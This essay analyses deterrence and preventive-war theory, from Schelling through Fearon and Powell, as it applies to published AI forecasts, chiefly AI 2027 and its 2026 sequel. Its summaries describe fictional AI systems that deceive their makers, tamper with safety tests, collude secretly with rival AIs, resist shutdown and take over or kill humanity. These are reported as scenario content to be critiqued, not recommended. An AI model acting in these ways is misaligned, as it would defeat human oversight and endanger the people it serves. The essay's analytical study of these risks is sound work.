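# How published AI futures treat deterrence between AI-empowered powers

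## What deterrence requires, and how to test a scenario for it

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. The idea is most familiar from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and neither tried. It also matters in the many futures with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that forecasters, economists and novelists have published. These futures often include two or more powers that could do each other great harm, and most of these powers stay at peace, at least for a time.

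A scenario could have two rival powers that each keep missiles on submarines the other cannot find. Neither attacks, because the attacker would be ruined in return. A second scenario could have the same arsenals, but with one power a year away from a machine that will locate and disable every missile its rival owns. If the rival knows this and lets its only protection lapse, a reader may fairly ask why it does not attack while it still can. The same question arises for AI 2027, a scenario in which leaders consider a war that never comes. Superintelligence Strategy tries to answer it with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime of threatened sabotage.

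### Surviving the first strike

Defence prevents an attack from succeeding, whether or not anyone punishes the attacker. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist and Cold War nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling wrote that a country with enough strength can repel or disarm an opponent regardless of what the opponent wants, whereas bargaining depends on what the opponent wants to avoid. A wall is a form of defence, while a threat to burn the attacker's capital is a form of deterrence, which works only if the attacker's government believes the threat and cares about the capital.

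A threat to retaliate deters little unless the country making it has second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a first strike. A first strike meant to destroy or disable that ability is called a disarming strike, or counterforce strike. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, the former White House official Nikita Lalwani listed three ways to undermine a second strike: destroy the whole arsenal at once, disable the networks that carry orders to it, or build missile defences good enough to stop what is left. None of these is easy. Her co-author Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that finds all but one has probably failed. He also noted that the US Navy was rather good at tracking Soviet submarines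 for part of the Cold War, because the boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters. A country's forces can therefore become vulnerable for a time, but one such vulnerability is not enough to make a disarming strike safe for the attacker.

In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) therefore counted the missiles a side could expect to have left after the enemy's first strike, not the number it owned beforehand. He warned that this count can reverse what traditional disarmament would conclude about a limit on missiles. Two small arsenals may be more dangerous than two large ones if each is small enough for the other to wipe out.

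Vulnerable forces are a danger even between governments that both want peace. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could become victims of their own logic, with each one's fear feeding the other's. The political scientist Jervis explained in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that when striking first brings a large advantage and war already looks likely, a peaceful government may attack because it expects to be attacked if it waits. Strategists call the absence of this pressure "crisis stability".

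The kind of attack Jervis described is preemptive, because the attacker believes the other side is about to strike. In a preventive attack, the attacker may not expect a strike, but fights now because the other side will be stronger later. Jervis noted that the early arms-control writers concentrated on how vulnerable weapons were and how likely war seemed, and left out how much each side expected peace to be worth. An account of preventive attack cannot leave this out, because the decision to attack depends on how good or bad the later peace will be.

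The classical account of deterrence was never as tidy as its reputation suggests. The historian Francis Gavin, in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, points out that Schelling recommended stability through mutual vulnerability while also advising President Kennedy, in the Berlin crisis of 1961, to plan limited nuclear strikes as signals of resolve. Mutual vulnerability also creates a practical difficulty, which strategists call the stability-instability paradox. If neither side can disarm the other, neither can easily threaten all-out war over anything less than an all-out attack. Jervis thinks the paradox is overstated, because limited fighting can get out of control and the fear of that also deters. Still, a secure arsenal protects a homeland better than it protects an ally or a lead in technology, and in AI futures the powers are usually competing for the lead in technology.

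The *Introduction* to a roundtable on emerging technologies in the *Texas National Security Review* describes how sensors, AI processing of intelligence and precise conventional missiles might together threaten mobile launchers and submarines. An attacker might then expect its victim to hesitate to answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. Governments that fear this may adopt launch-on-warning or let field commanders decide on nuclear use. Both measures protect the ability to retaliate but make a crisis somewhat less stable.

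### Why rational governments fight

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) took the central puzzle to be why two governments that know fighting will harm them both fail to agree beforehand on roughly the outcome it would produce.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, gives an example in which Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville. Suppose that war would do each side damage worth a tenth of the prize. Strongland can then expect 70% of the prize from fighting and Weakville 10%, so both would prefer any split that gives Strongland between 70% and 90%, which is called the bargaining range. This range exists as long as war does damage, however lopsided the odds, so one side's expectation of winning doesn't explain a war, and neither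 does the lack of a world government to stop it.

Fearon found two sound explanations. One is that states have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. In 1904 Russian leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if the attack began immediately. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate, because announcing its strength without details would have convinced nobody, and giving details would have revealed the plan.

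The other explanation is the commitment problem. Even when neither side is mistaken about anything, a bargain that both prefer to war fails because one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff in town, neither can credibly promise not to. Repetition does not discourage cheating here as it does in ordinary dealings, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate.

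For states, the gunslingers' problem depends on how much it helps to strike first. Suppose a side wins with probability 0.9 if it attacks first and 0.1 if it is attacked first, a gap of 0.8. In Fearon's model, no peaceful division can enforce itself when that gap exceeds the total harm war would do to the two sides. If the harm is 0.2 each, at least one side always has a reason to attack, but if it is 0.6 each, peace can hold. Fearon doubted that this logic alone has caused many wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, he found none who reasoned that someone was bound to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thought it more plausible that a first-strike advantage narrows the bargaining range, which makes it easier for some other cause to lead to war.

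Fearon took preventive motives more seriously, and their logic is less obvious. Suppose one power is rising and another declining. The rising power does not want a war now, while it is weak, and would gladly offer the other a generous, permanent share of whatever is in dispute to avoid one. It can hand over today's share but only promise the later ones, because once it is stronger it can demand a better deal, which its weakened rival will have to accept. The declining power can foresee this, which gives it a motive to fight now. Fearon stresses that it can have this motive even if it expects no future attack, because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept.

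Fearon's example is Germany before the First World War, whose leaders risked a general war partly because Russian military power was growing. Russia might have liked to promise moderation in the Balkans, but once it was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had to give way there, and Russia would have pressed further whatever its leaders had once intended. This made German leaders more willing to take that risk, but Fearon does not claim that it caused the war by itself, since Berlin seems to have hoped that Russia would back down.

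Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that preventive and preemptive war share the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. Preemptive war fits because a government that declines to strike first shifts power to its rival, which can then strike first. In the preventive case, suppose war destroys a fraction d of the stake and the rising side's chance of victory grows by Δ. If the states care enough about the future, the declining side fights when Δ(1 − d) > d. If war would destroy a fifth of the stake, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy half, the shift would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. Slow change is also less dangerous than sudden change, because small yearly concessions can keep a slowly declining power from fighting.

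Rapid AI progress would bring large shifts if forecasters are right. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on the period in which AI automates research, describes two ways peace could then fail. There may be no peaceful arrangement that everyone has an interest in keeping, for instance because the leading power will soon outmatch the rest of the world and cannot credibly promise not to disempower it. Or such an arrangement may exist, but political leaders may fail to find it in time.

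### The condition for a preventive attack

A simplified version of Fearon's result puts the decision in one line. The declining side attacks when

p₁ − c > (1 − δ) + δ · max(0, p₂ − c)

Here p₁ is the share of the stake it can expect to win if it fights now, p₂ the share if it fights later, and c its own cost of war. Payoffs are scaled so that holding the whole stake forever is worth 1. The future has weight δ, between 0 and 1, and the present has weight 1 − δ.

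The left side is the value of fighting now, which is the expected winnings less the cost. The right side is the most that peace can offer. The rising side can give up the entire stake for the present period, which is worth 1 − δ. After that, it has no reason to leave the declining side more than the declining side could get by fighting, which is p₂ − c. If fighting would then be worse for the declining side than having nothing, it will submit even if the rising side takes everything, so this term cannot fall below zero. Fearon's own inequality has no such floor. This makes no difference when the cost of war is low, but when the cost is high, the formula without a floor would let the rising side take more than the entire stake.

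Suppose a power has even odds of winning a war now, p₁ = 0.5, but will soon have only a one-in-ten chance, p₂ = 0.1, with δ = 0.9. If war costs c = 0.2, fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Peace is worth 0.1 for the present and nothing afterwards, because p₂ − c = 0.1 − 0.2 is below zero. The power attacks, since 0.3 is more than 0.1. If war costs 0.6, fighting is worth −0.1 and peace is still worth 0.1, so the power keeps the peace. The threshold is c = 0.4, where fighting and peace are both worth 0.1.

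A believable promise would prevent war in the cheap-war case. Suppose the rising side could bind itself to leave its rival a quarter of the stake in every later period. Peace would then be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325 to the declining side, slightly more than the 0.3 it gets from war, and the rising side would keep three quarters of the future without a fight, so both would agree. But in the later periods the weakened side would get only −0.1 from fighting, so it would accept nothing if the rising side insisted. Both sides know this in advance, so the bargain fails. If the shift in power were small enough, no promise would be needed. For example, if the declining side expected to slip only from 0.5 to 0.45, with war still reducing its payoff by 0.2, it could get 0.25 by fighting later, and peace would again be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325.

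In the expensive-war case, the declining power keeps the peace and ends with nothing. Deterrence has worked, because the expected losses from war restrained the declining power, but that was the side about to lose. A scenario in which a nuclear power watches a rival pull ahead and does not attack may therefore be consistent with the theory, provided that an attack would still bring ruinous retaliation. A scenario is inconsistent with the theory if its author assumes that war would bring small losses, the shift in power is large, and the loser is well informed, yet takes peace for granted.

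The condition assumes two players, one jump in power and odds that both sides know, and it treats each government as a single rational mind. It also applies to attacks short of war, since c is the cost of whatever the declining side would do, and sabotage may cost far less than invasion. Given these simplifications, the inequality is better used to check a story's logic than to make a forecast.

### Five questions for any scenario

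The theory comes down to five questions that a reader can put to any future with rival powers in it.

1. Who can destroy what? It is one thing to be able to destroy a rival's cities and another to be able to destroy the weapons with which the rival would answer. AI futures add data centres and the AI systems themselves to the list of targets. Much depends on the offence-defence balance, that is, how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully, at equal investment. In a multipolar world, where several actors hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest, the answer may differ from pair to pair.

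2. Does anyone gain the power to disarm a rival? Many AI scenarios speak of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others if it chooses. Wealth alone does not confer it. Winter-Levy's example, in the 80,000 Hours interview, is that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's and yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on matters that Moscow cares about enough to risk nuclear escalation. A scenario in which economic or scientific superiority turns into domination needs some account of what happened to the submarines.

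3. Does the loser see it coming, and can it act? A government that learns of the shift only when it is complete has no decision to make. One that learns early needs a usable means of attack, and good enough information to aim it. Mistakes count here as well: *AI takeoff and nuclear war* raises the case of a government that fights because it wrongly believes a rival is close to an insurmountable lead.

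4. What does the loser do, and what reason does the author give? It may attack, sabotage, bargain, hurry to catch up, or submit. Each can be rational under some values of p₁, p₂, c and δ, and the author's reason, if there is one, usually shows which values the scenario needs.

5. Why would a promise of restraint be believed? Good intentions are not enough, because intentions can change and the temptation comes from the situation. Fearon notes one remedy, which is for the rising side to hand over or limit the sources of its new strength. European powers once did something similar when a state that had gained territory allowed its rivals compensating gains. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests treaties with a trusted AI as arbiter and enforcer, and concedes that nobody could yet trust one that far.

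### Five labels for the answers

Authors differ in how much justification they give for the peace or war they describe. Five labels cover the range, and the examples in the table are invented.

| Label | How the text treats deterrence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stipulated | As a premise | "In this world no city can harm another." |
| Asserted | As a bare claim | "Neither side dared to attack." |
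| Argued | With reasons | "Neither side attacked, because each had submarines that the other could not find." |
| Modelled | With stated capabilities and payoffs from which the outcome follows | "Forty missiles survive any first strike, ten would cost the attacker more than it could win, and so neither attacks." |
| Denied | As something that will fail | "Once the leader could find every submarine, the threat of retaliation no longer protected anyone." |

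Whether a scenario stipulates peace or asserts it depends on what the author is doing. An author studying trade between rival AI powers can openly assume at the outset that there will be no war, and the study loses nothing. But an author who describes an arms race and then reports that it stayed peaceful is making a claim about how arms races go. A model differs from an argument in that a reader can change a number and see whether the peace still holds. In the example above, it fails if only five missiles survive, whereas the sentence about submarines doesn't indicate how many would have to stay hidden. A single work can also have several labels, one for each pair of powers or each stage of its plot.

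How much support a claim needs depends on the kind of work it appears in. A policy paper is meant to persuade governments to stake their safety on its reasoning, so an unsupported central claim is a serious defect. A forecast presented as likely should include reasons, though perhaps not each side's payoffs. A novel or an illustrative narrative needs less support still, because it has to follow one course of events and cannot explain why it rejected every alternative, so the absence of a model is not by itself an error.

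## AI 2027: two endings, and a war that is considered but never comes

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) is a forecast of advanced AI written as a story with dates, characters and two endings. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote it with the blogger Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. According to Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox of 80,000 Hours, millions of people have read it, including the American vice president. In the story, an invented American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research and so reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every mental task. An invented Chinese company, DeepCent, is close behind. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and AI kills humanity in 2030.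 In the "slowdown" ending, it shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer systems, which leave a small American committee with enormous power. The United States and China do not go to war in either ending, although officials in both countries consider it.

### Both governments prepare to attack

The two countries attack each other's computers well before anyone talks of war. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, one of OpenBrain's earlier models, and the president orders cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent in return. The attacks do little immediate harm, because China has moved 40% of its AI computing power to a guarded site, cut off from outside networks, at the Tianwan nuclear power station. Both sides then move forces around Taiwan. The peace in *AI 2027* is therefore only an absence of open war. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander later gave a reason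 for starting with computers. He expected AI hacking to frighten people before AI bioterrorism did, partly because AI was improving especially fast at writing code.

By August 2027 the White House can see that AI systems are doing most of the AI research. Defence officials ask whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent blind and defenceless against cyberattack. Diplomats ask whether America and China could avoid a nuclear war if AI threatened to overturn deterrence, but no character answers any of these questions.

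In AI 2027, American companies together have 70% of the world's AI computing power. OpenBrain alone has 20%, and DeepCent has 10%. OpenBrain's AI systems multiply the speed of its research on algorithms by 25, and DeepCent's multiply theirs by 10. China is two months behind, and two months of this research at OpenBrain's pace equals about four years at the ordinary pace.

The White House draws up plans in case America's lead is threatened. It could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to take computing power from weaker American companies and give it to OpenBrain. As a final option, it asks the Pentagon to plan physical ("kinetic") attacks on Chinese data centres. In Beijing, doves want to try harder to steal OpenBrain's models, while hawks want action against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produces more than 80% of American AI chips. China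 also sounds out American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success.

Both governments are considering preventive attack. China fears that an AI gap it cannot close will soon become a military gap. The United States is ahead but is planning what to do if it loses its lead. Both are motivated by the expected decline that Fearon described.

More than half of China's AI computing power is at Tianwan, so one successful raid could cripple DeepCent, whereas OpenBrain's data centres are spread across the United States. But a raid on Tianwan would hit a site at the world's largest nuclear power station. Chinese action against Taiwan might stop the supply of new chips, but America would keep the ones it already had. In the race timeline, AI goes from the level of the best human researchers in August to superintelligence in December, so a shortage of new chips might come too late to matter.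 AI 2027 supplies these facts, which could have made both governments hesitate, but none of its characters reasons from them.

In October a whistleblower tells the press about Agent-4, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. India, Israel, Russia and China join them, so several nuclear-armed governments now know what OpenBrain is doing and want it to stop. In Washington a committee of officials and company executives debates whether to slow down. Those who want to continue point out that a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with physical strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. They consider both options extreme and unlikely. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

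### The race ending: who keeps the peace during the build-up?

By November 2027, DeepCent has fallen three months behind. The General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party understands that advanced AI could soon let the United States easily overthrow his government. Chinese safety researchers have also persuaded him that AI might turn against its makers. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

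The General Secretary now has a strong motive for a preventive attack, because he expects his government to become defenceless and has failed to negotiate a way to prevent it. Yet AI 2027 never shows him considering force after his offer fails.

If China's leader expects no chance in a later war, p₂ is zero, and the condition for a preventive attack is p₁ − c > 1 − δ. Only months remain before the balance shifts, so the present period counts for little, and 1 − δ might be 0.05. Suppose also that a war now would give China a 30% chance of saving everything it stands to lose. With these invented numbers, China should attack if the damage it would suffer from war is less than a quarter of the stake, because 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. Chinese leaders would keep the peace if they expected American nuclear retaliation, which would put c far above that level, or if they thought an attack would fail, which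 would put p₁ close to zero. Either reason would fit the story, but AI 2027 doesn't give one.

The arms build-up follows in 2028. Agent-4 has secretly designed Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and by the middle of the year American officials accept nearly every recommendation Agent-5 makes. Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using AI to develop terrifying weapons and to prepare a nuclear first strike. In Beijing, Chinese AI systems make the same argument about the United States. Both countries open special economic zones where AI directs the construction of factories, and by the end of the year they are producing a million robots a month.

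Some of the new weapons would threaten a second strike directly. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues list ideas for what Agent-5 could offer the Pentagon, including a few thousand undersea drones that would find and follow enemy nuclear submarines, ready to attack them all at once, and a swarm of small drones that spies could smuggle to within a few kilometres of data centres and military bases. By 2029 both countries also have new missile interceptors and new missiles that are harder to intercept. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, in their interview with Rodriguez, leave open whether AI can give a state the power to disarm a nuclear rival. *AI 2027* leaves it open too, since it does not say whether the drones ever go to sea or whether the new missiles would get past the new interceptors. A reader therefore cannot tell whether either country still has a second strike in 2029.

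Each government hears from its most trusted adviser that the other is preparing to strike first, and each is building weapons that would give an advantage to whichever side did. Cold War strategists would have found this alarming. Jervis thought that a peaceful government might attack under these conditions simply because it was afraid to wait.

The best explanation for the peace is a deal between the two sides' AI advisers. Early in 2028 the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same if it had the chance. The two systems agree to support each other's interests against the humans. An arms race serves both of them, since it leads people to build robots and put AI in charge of weapons and factories, but a war could destroy what they need. Human nuclear weapons also restrain Agent-5 in this ending. According to a footnote, it avoids risks because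 people still have these weapons and might be able to stop it permanently.

Readers have to piece this explanation together from the main text and the notes, but it accounts for most of 2028 and 2029. It does not cover the weeks after the president refused China's concessions, when the Chinese government was still making its own decisions and the two AI systems had not yet made a deal. It also moves the problem from the governments to the AI systems. Agent-5 is by now much more capable than DeepCent-2, so DeepCent-2 ought to fear that Agent-5 will break their agreement as soon as it can.

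In 2029 the two systems propose a treaty under which a single successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 serves the two AI systems, though the governments believe it is designed to help both countries flourish. AI 2027 says the systems compromised because they "didn't want to have to fight each other." That cannot be the whole explanation, since most governments that go to war would also rather not fight.

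Consensus-1 is a better answer because its design addresses the commitment problem. Both countries would gradually replace their AI systems, under inspection, with the one they had designed together. If one country cheated when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight all of its opponent's infrastructure and the 30% of its own that already obeyed the treaty. Hidden data centres would become less useful to a cheat over time, because the converted systems in its own country would have orders to find them. Neither side would have to trust the other's promises, since breaking them would become harder with every chip converted.

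The scheme offers little protection at the start, when almost none of the chips have changed over. It also depends on giving a superintelligence exactly the goals its designers intend, which nobody can do today. The larger problem is that China's reason to attack is strongest before America has superintelligence, and the treaty becomes possible only afterwards.

Consensus-1 has no rival left, and in mid-2030 it kills humanity with biological weapons. Drones then kill the few survivors, including sailors on submarines. A second strike requires a crew that survives an attack on its country, but these sailors have no enemy capital to target.

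### The slowdown ending: a threat, a gamble and a secret bargain

In the other ending OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and develops the models Safer-1 to Safer-4, the first of which is less capable than Agent-4 but easier to monitor. America loses its lead as a result, and by December 2027 OpenBrain and DeepCent have AI of similar ability. The White House had prepared for this in August. It uses the milder of its plans and gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American competitors, which raises the company's share of the world total from 20% to 50%, or five times DeepCent's. The plan to attack Chinese data centres does not come up again, perhaps because the extra computing power gave America a way to regain its lead without a war.

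AI 2027 describes the position in December as a "cyberwarfare deadlock", but both sides continue to hack each other with some success. American attacks, and DeepCent's precautions against them, slow Chinese research by about 25%, rising to 40% by February 2028. For instance, DeepCent has to check its training data many times in case the Americans have tampered with it. AI 2027 cites a theory paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe as predicting that AI will eventually favour cyberdefence, although in the story the advantage is moving towards the American attackers. Because sabotage hurts China more, it gives China a further reason to act before it falls too far behind, even though it might seem to offer both governments a safer outlet than war.

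In *AI 2027*, China fears that America will use its advantage in computing power to build an insurmountable lead. It wants both countries to slow down, and it considers going to war if America refuses. It was preparing to invade Taiwan anyway. A footnote here cites *Superintelligence Strategy*, the report that proposed MAIM, and summarises it as arguing that the logic of nuclear deterrence applies to some extent to advanced AI. *AI 2027* does not work out what that logic would imply for China in its story.

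Diplomats consider several alternatives to war. The two countries could stop developing AI, merge their research into one international project, or set up an international regulator. Each country would have to check that the other was not cheating, which it could do by using spies, sending inspectors to make sure that chips were switched off, fitting the chips with devices that report what they are computing, or using AI to detect lies. According to their engineers and AI systems, the monitoring devices could work. But neither government wants to look as if it has given in, and neither is convinced that the technology would keep the other honest. They adopt none of the alternatives, and the United States tightens its export controls.

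AI 2027 explains why the two governments fail to reach a deal, but not why that failure does not lead to war. China had considered fighting if it could not get a slowdown, yet it does not fight when it fails to get one.

In February 2028 OpenBrain's Safer-3 speeds up research 200-fold, and DeepCent's system 150-fold. When the president asks Safer-3 for advice, it warns that if America holds its AI back while China does not, China will gain an overwhelming advantage. America could instead race ahead until it was able to crush China militarily or bring it down from within, but China might realise this and go to war, possibly with nuclear weapons. China is already making vague threats to do so. Safer-3 also describes a compromise that would give each side most of what it wants. The president chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose". He hopes that China will not go to war, and that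 if it does, the two sides can make a deal before the war turns nuclear.

The president discounts China's threats much as Russian leaders discounted Japan's willingness to fight in 1904. Unlike them, he turns out to be right, but AI 2027 does not describe the Chinese deliberations that led to this outcome. It comes closest to an explanation when it mentions that DeepCent's system is making similar arguments in Beijing. DeepCent's research is still fairly close behind OpenBrain's, so Chinese leaders may believe that they can win the race and have no need to attack first.

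OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April 2028 with Safer-4. The United States and China are both building robot armies, much smaller than their human armies but far more advanced. At a summit in June, the American delegates warn the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably deceiving its makers, and offer to prove it if they can examine the model itself. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. They do agree to run a set of American tests, which DeepCent-2 passes, but the Americans reply that it may have tampered with them. The Americans are right, but they cannot prove it unless China gives them access to the model, its most valuable secret.

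The following month DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it cares nothing for China, and asks what Safer-4 will offer for its cooperation. The two systems divide the resources of outer space by something close to a mathematical calculation. Safer-4 gets most of them, because it and the United States are stronger, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. In return for a few percent more of the resources, DeepCent-2 agrees to let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with one of America's choosing. Fearon thought governments ought to prefer this kind of bargain to war, but the Chinese government gets nothing from this one, because DeepCent-2 negotiated for itself instead of for China.

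The two systems also write a second, public treaty that gives both countries nearly everything they want. Consensus-1 will enforce it alongside the secret one. Both countries agree to replace their chips, at the same pace, with new ones that can run only treaty-abiding AI, so that neither gains by pulling out. They can convert the most important chips first, so either country would lose a lot by cheating even early on. This partly fixes the scheme's weakness in the race ending. Once most chips have been replaced, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty. Both governments sign, and by August tensions are starting to ease.

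AI 2027 does not mention nuclear weapons in its account of the treaty, so China presumably still has its missiles and submarines. But it has lost control of the AI systems that advise its government and run much of its army. Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the government's own AI sabotages its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup follows, aided by drones, and then elections are held. Other countries join a world government that is named the United Nations but is plainly under American control.

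China's leaders were therefore right to be afraid, and the treaty that reassured them also helped bring about their fall. Their arsenal could deter an attack from abroad but not a betrayal by their own AI. An AI already at work inside the Chinese military might also have been able to cut the networks that carry orders to the weapons, one of the dangers on Lalwani's list, although AI 2027 does not say that it did. AI 2027 says even less about Russia. Russia hinted at "strategic countermeasures" in February 2028, but the scenario never explains what these were or why a country with thousands of nuclear warheads did not use them to stay independent.

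### Where the authors give reasons

No single label fits the whole scenario, because the authors give reasons for the peace at some stages and not at others.

| Stage | Who has a motive to attack | Reason given for peace | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2027, before the endings divide | China, and the United States if it loses its lead | Strikes on the Chinese project seem extreme | Asserted |
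| Race ending, November 2027 to early 2028 | China | None | Asserted |
| Race ending, early 2028 to 2029 | Both, from fear of a first strike | The AI systems have agreed to cooperate | Argued |
| Slowdown ending, December 2027 to July 2028 | China | The president's hope that China will not fight | Asserted |
| Slowdown ending, from July 2028 | China, if it learned of the secret bargain | A treaty that AI enforces, and Chinese ignorance of its secret part | Argued |

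AI 2027 does not model deterrence. It estimates computing power, research speed and the output of robot factories, but not how many warheads would survive a first strike or what losses either government would expect from a war. Five supplementary forecasts support the scenario on compute, timelines, AI goals, security and the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself. The security forecast comes closest to deterrence because it covers theft and sabotage, but none of the five is about war. AI 2027 does not deny that deterrence works. Officials in the scenario fear that it will fail, and the story ends without showing whether it would have.

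### The authors' defence and their critics

AI 2027 does not claim to know how such a confrontation would go. It calls its task impossible and compares it to predicting the course of a third world war that broke out in 2027. To be concrete, it depicts one future out of many, and it mentions other branches that were explored during the writing. It also warns that its forecasts become much more uncertain after 2026, when AI begins to speed up AI research and past trends become a poorer guide. Every event in the scenario that bears on deterrence comes after 2026.

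*AI 2027*'s strongest evidence on whether China would refrain from war is probably a set of about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies. More than 100 people also commented on the scenario. The exercises can show whether people playing the Chinese leadership tend to choose war when they are losing. But *AI 2027* does not report how many ended in war, so readers cannot use them to judge whether China's restraint is plausible. Even a low number would need some caution, because the players have nothing at stake.

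Prediction markets offer some support for the absence of war in *AI 2027*, though not for the reasoning behind it. The forum essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* reports that Manifold, a prediction market, put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. At these odds, a scenario meant to show the single most likely path should show peace. The essay instead criticizes AI forecasts for tending to assume that any war with China would be about AI, when Taiwan could cause one for older reasons. *AI 2027* mentions the preparations for an invasion but treats them as one more consideration in the AI race.

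Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* is the fullest published criticism of the scenario's geopolitics. The reviewer calls it "extremely unrealistic" that American leaders would be jubilant about a decisive lead, or would gamble that China would not go to war. The reviewer argues that great powers want to preserve a stable balance. They would understand that even the appearance of a decisive lead could frighten a rival into acting, and they would look for ways to verify each other's capabilities. The reviewer also doubts that AI would give one country a decisive strategic advantage, since new AI weapons would have to contend with the existing nuclear balance.

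The reviewer is right that the president's gamble needs more explanation than it gets. The claim about great powers is less certain, since governments that both want stability can still fail to achieve it, and Schelling's advice during the Berlin crisis shows that even theorists of stability did not always put it first. The reviewer also mentions that the philosopher Bertrand Russell once argued that America should threaten or start a war before the Soviet Union could build an atomic bomb. The American government did not start one. In *AI 2027*, too, the argument for preventive war is made but not acted on, but historians can at least look for the real government's reasons.

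According to the same review, one of the authors called the scenario conservative because in it "nobody does an insane thing". But a preventive attack by the General Secretary in November 2027 could have been rational, so the absence of insane acts may not explain the absence of war.

Other writers have suggested reasons for China's restraint that *AI 2027* could have used. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sets out the argument that China would probably notice an American takeoff in time to respond, unless an unexpected breakthrough took it by surprise. China does notice in *AI 2027*, so surprise cannot explain its restraint. IAPS also lists the argument that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. This would explain China's restraint, because a country whose missiles will still protect it next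 year has little reason to attack now. But it would also make an American victory much less likely. The slowdown ending partly avoids this problem because China's government falls to a coup, which missiles can't prevent. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, questions a different assumption by asking what would happen if both sides gained the powers of advanced AI.

Outside the story, the authors have been more direct about the risk of war. In a list of lessons from the scenario, they write that the race to superintelligence will end in war, a deal or "effective surrender", because the leading country will by default gain a decisive advantage and its rivals may prefer fighting to giving in. Both of their endings contain a deal. Their follow-up essay, according to Axios in *First look* (2026), calls for an agreement between all the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the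 United States and China. In *AI 2027*, the two governments reject such a slowdown in December 2027, partly because neither believes it could catch the other cheating.

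## The 2026 sequel: several rival AIs that bargain instead of fighting

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a second scenario on its blog, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld 2026). It restarts 2027 with different assumptions rather than continuing the earlier story. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind it, while DeepCent begins more than six months behind. Agent-4, the OpenBrain system that works against its makers, now resists when they try to shut it down. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* it gives in, which Kokotajlo now admits was a flaw in the story. Among the smaller changes, AI is slightly easier to align with human aims, the American government is somewhat more competent, and AI is better at persuading people. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the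 events and consider them at least plausible.

### Three AIs and what each could do

By December 2027 three AIs hold most of the power. Elara-3, which is loyal to the United States, belongs to Elaris, which has absorbed NeuroMorph and bought most of OpenBrain's computing power on the president's orders. Deep-2, the Chinese system, controls a substantial part of China's military technology but has goals of its own. Agent-4 no longer runs at OpenBrain, but more than a dozen governments use it, including those of Russia, Iran, India and Pakistan. Many of them have put it in charge of aiming drones and cruise missiles. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are secret allies and have biological and conventional weapons, but neither has got into any country's nuclear command system.

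China takes the lead in early November, and the United States narrowly recovers it by December. America has far more computing power, so Elara-3 will soon be much stronger than its rivals. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at 10% and, like Fearon's declining power, expect it to shrink if they wait.

### From an air strike to a treaty

The alliance between Agent-4 and Deep-2 also has a commitment problem, because each would do best to cooperate while it needed the other and then seize power alone. They deal with this in October by merging their operations inside DeepCent, so that neither can do without the other.

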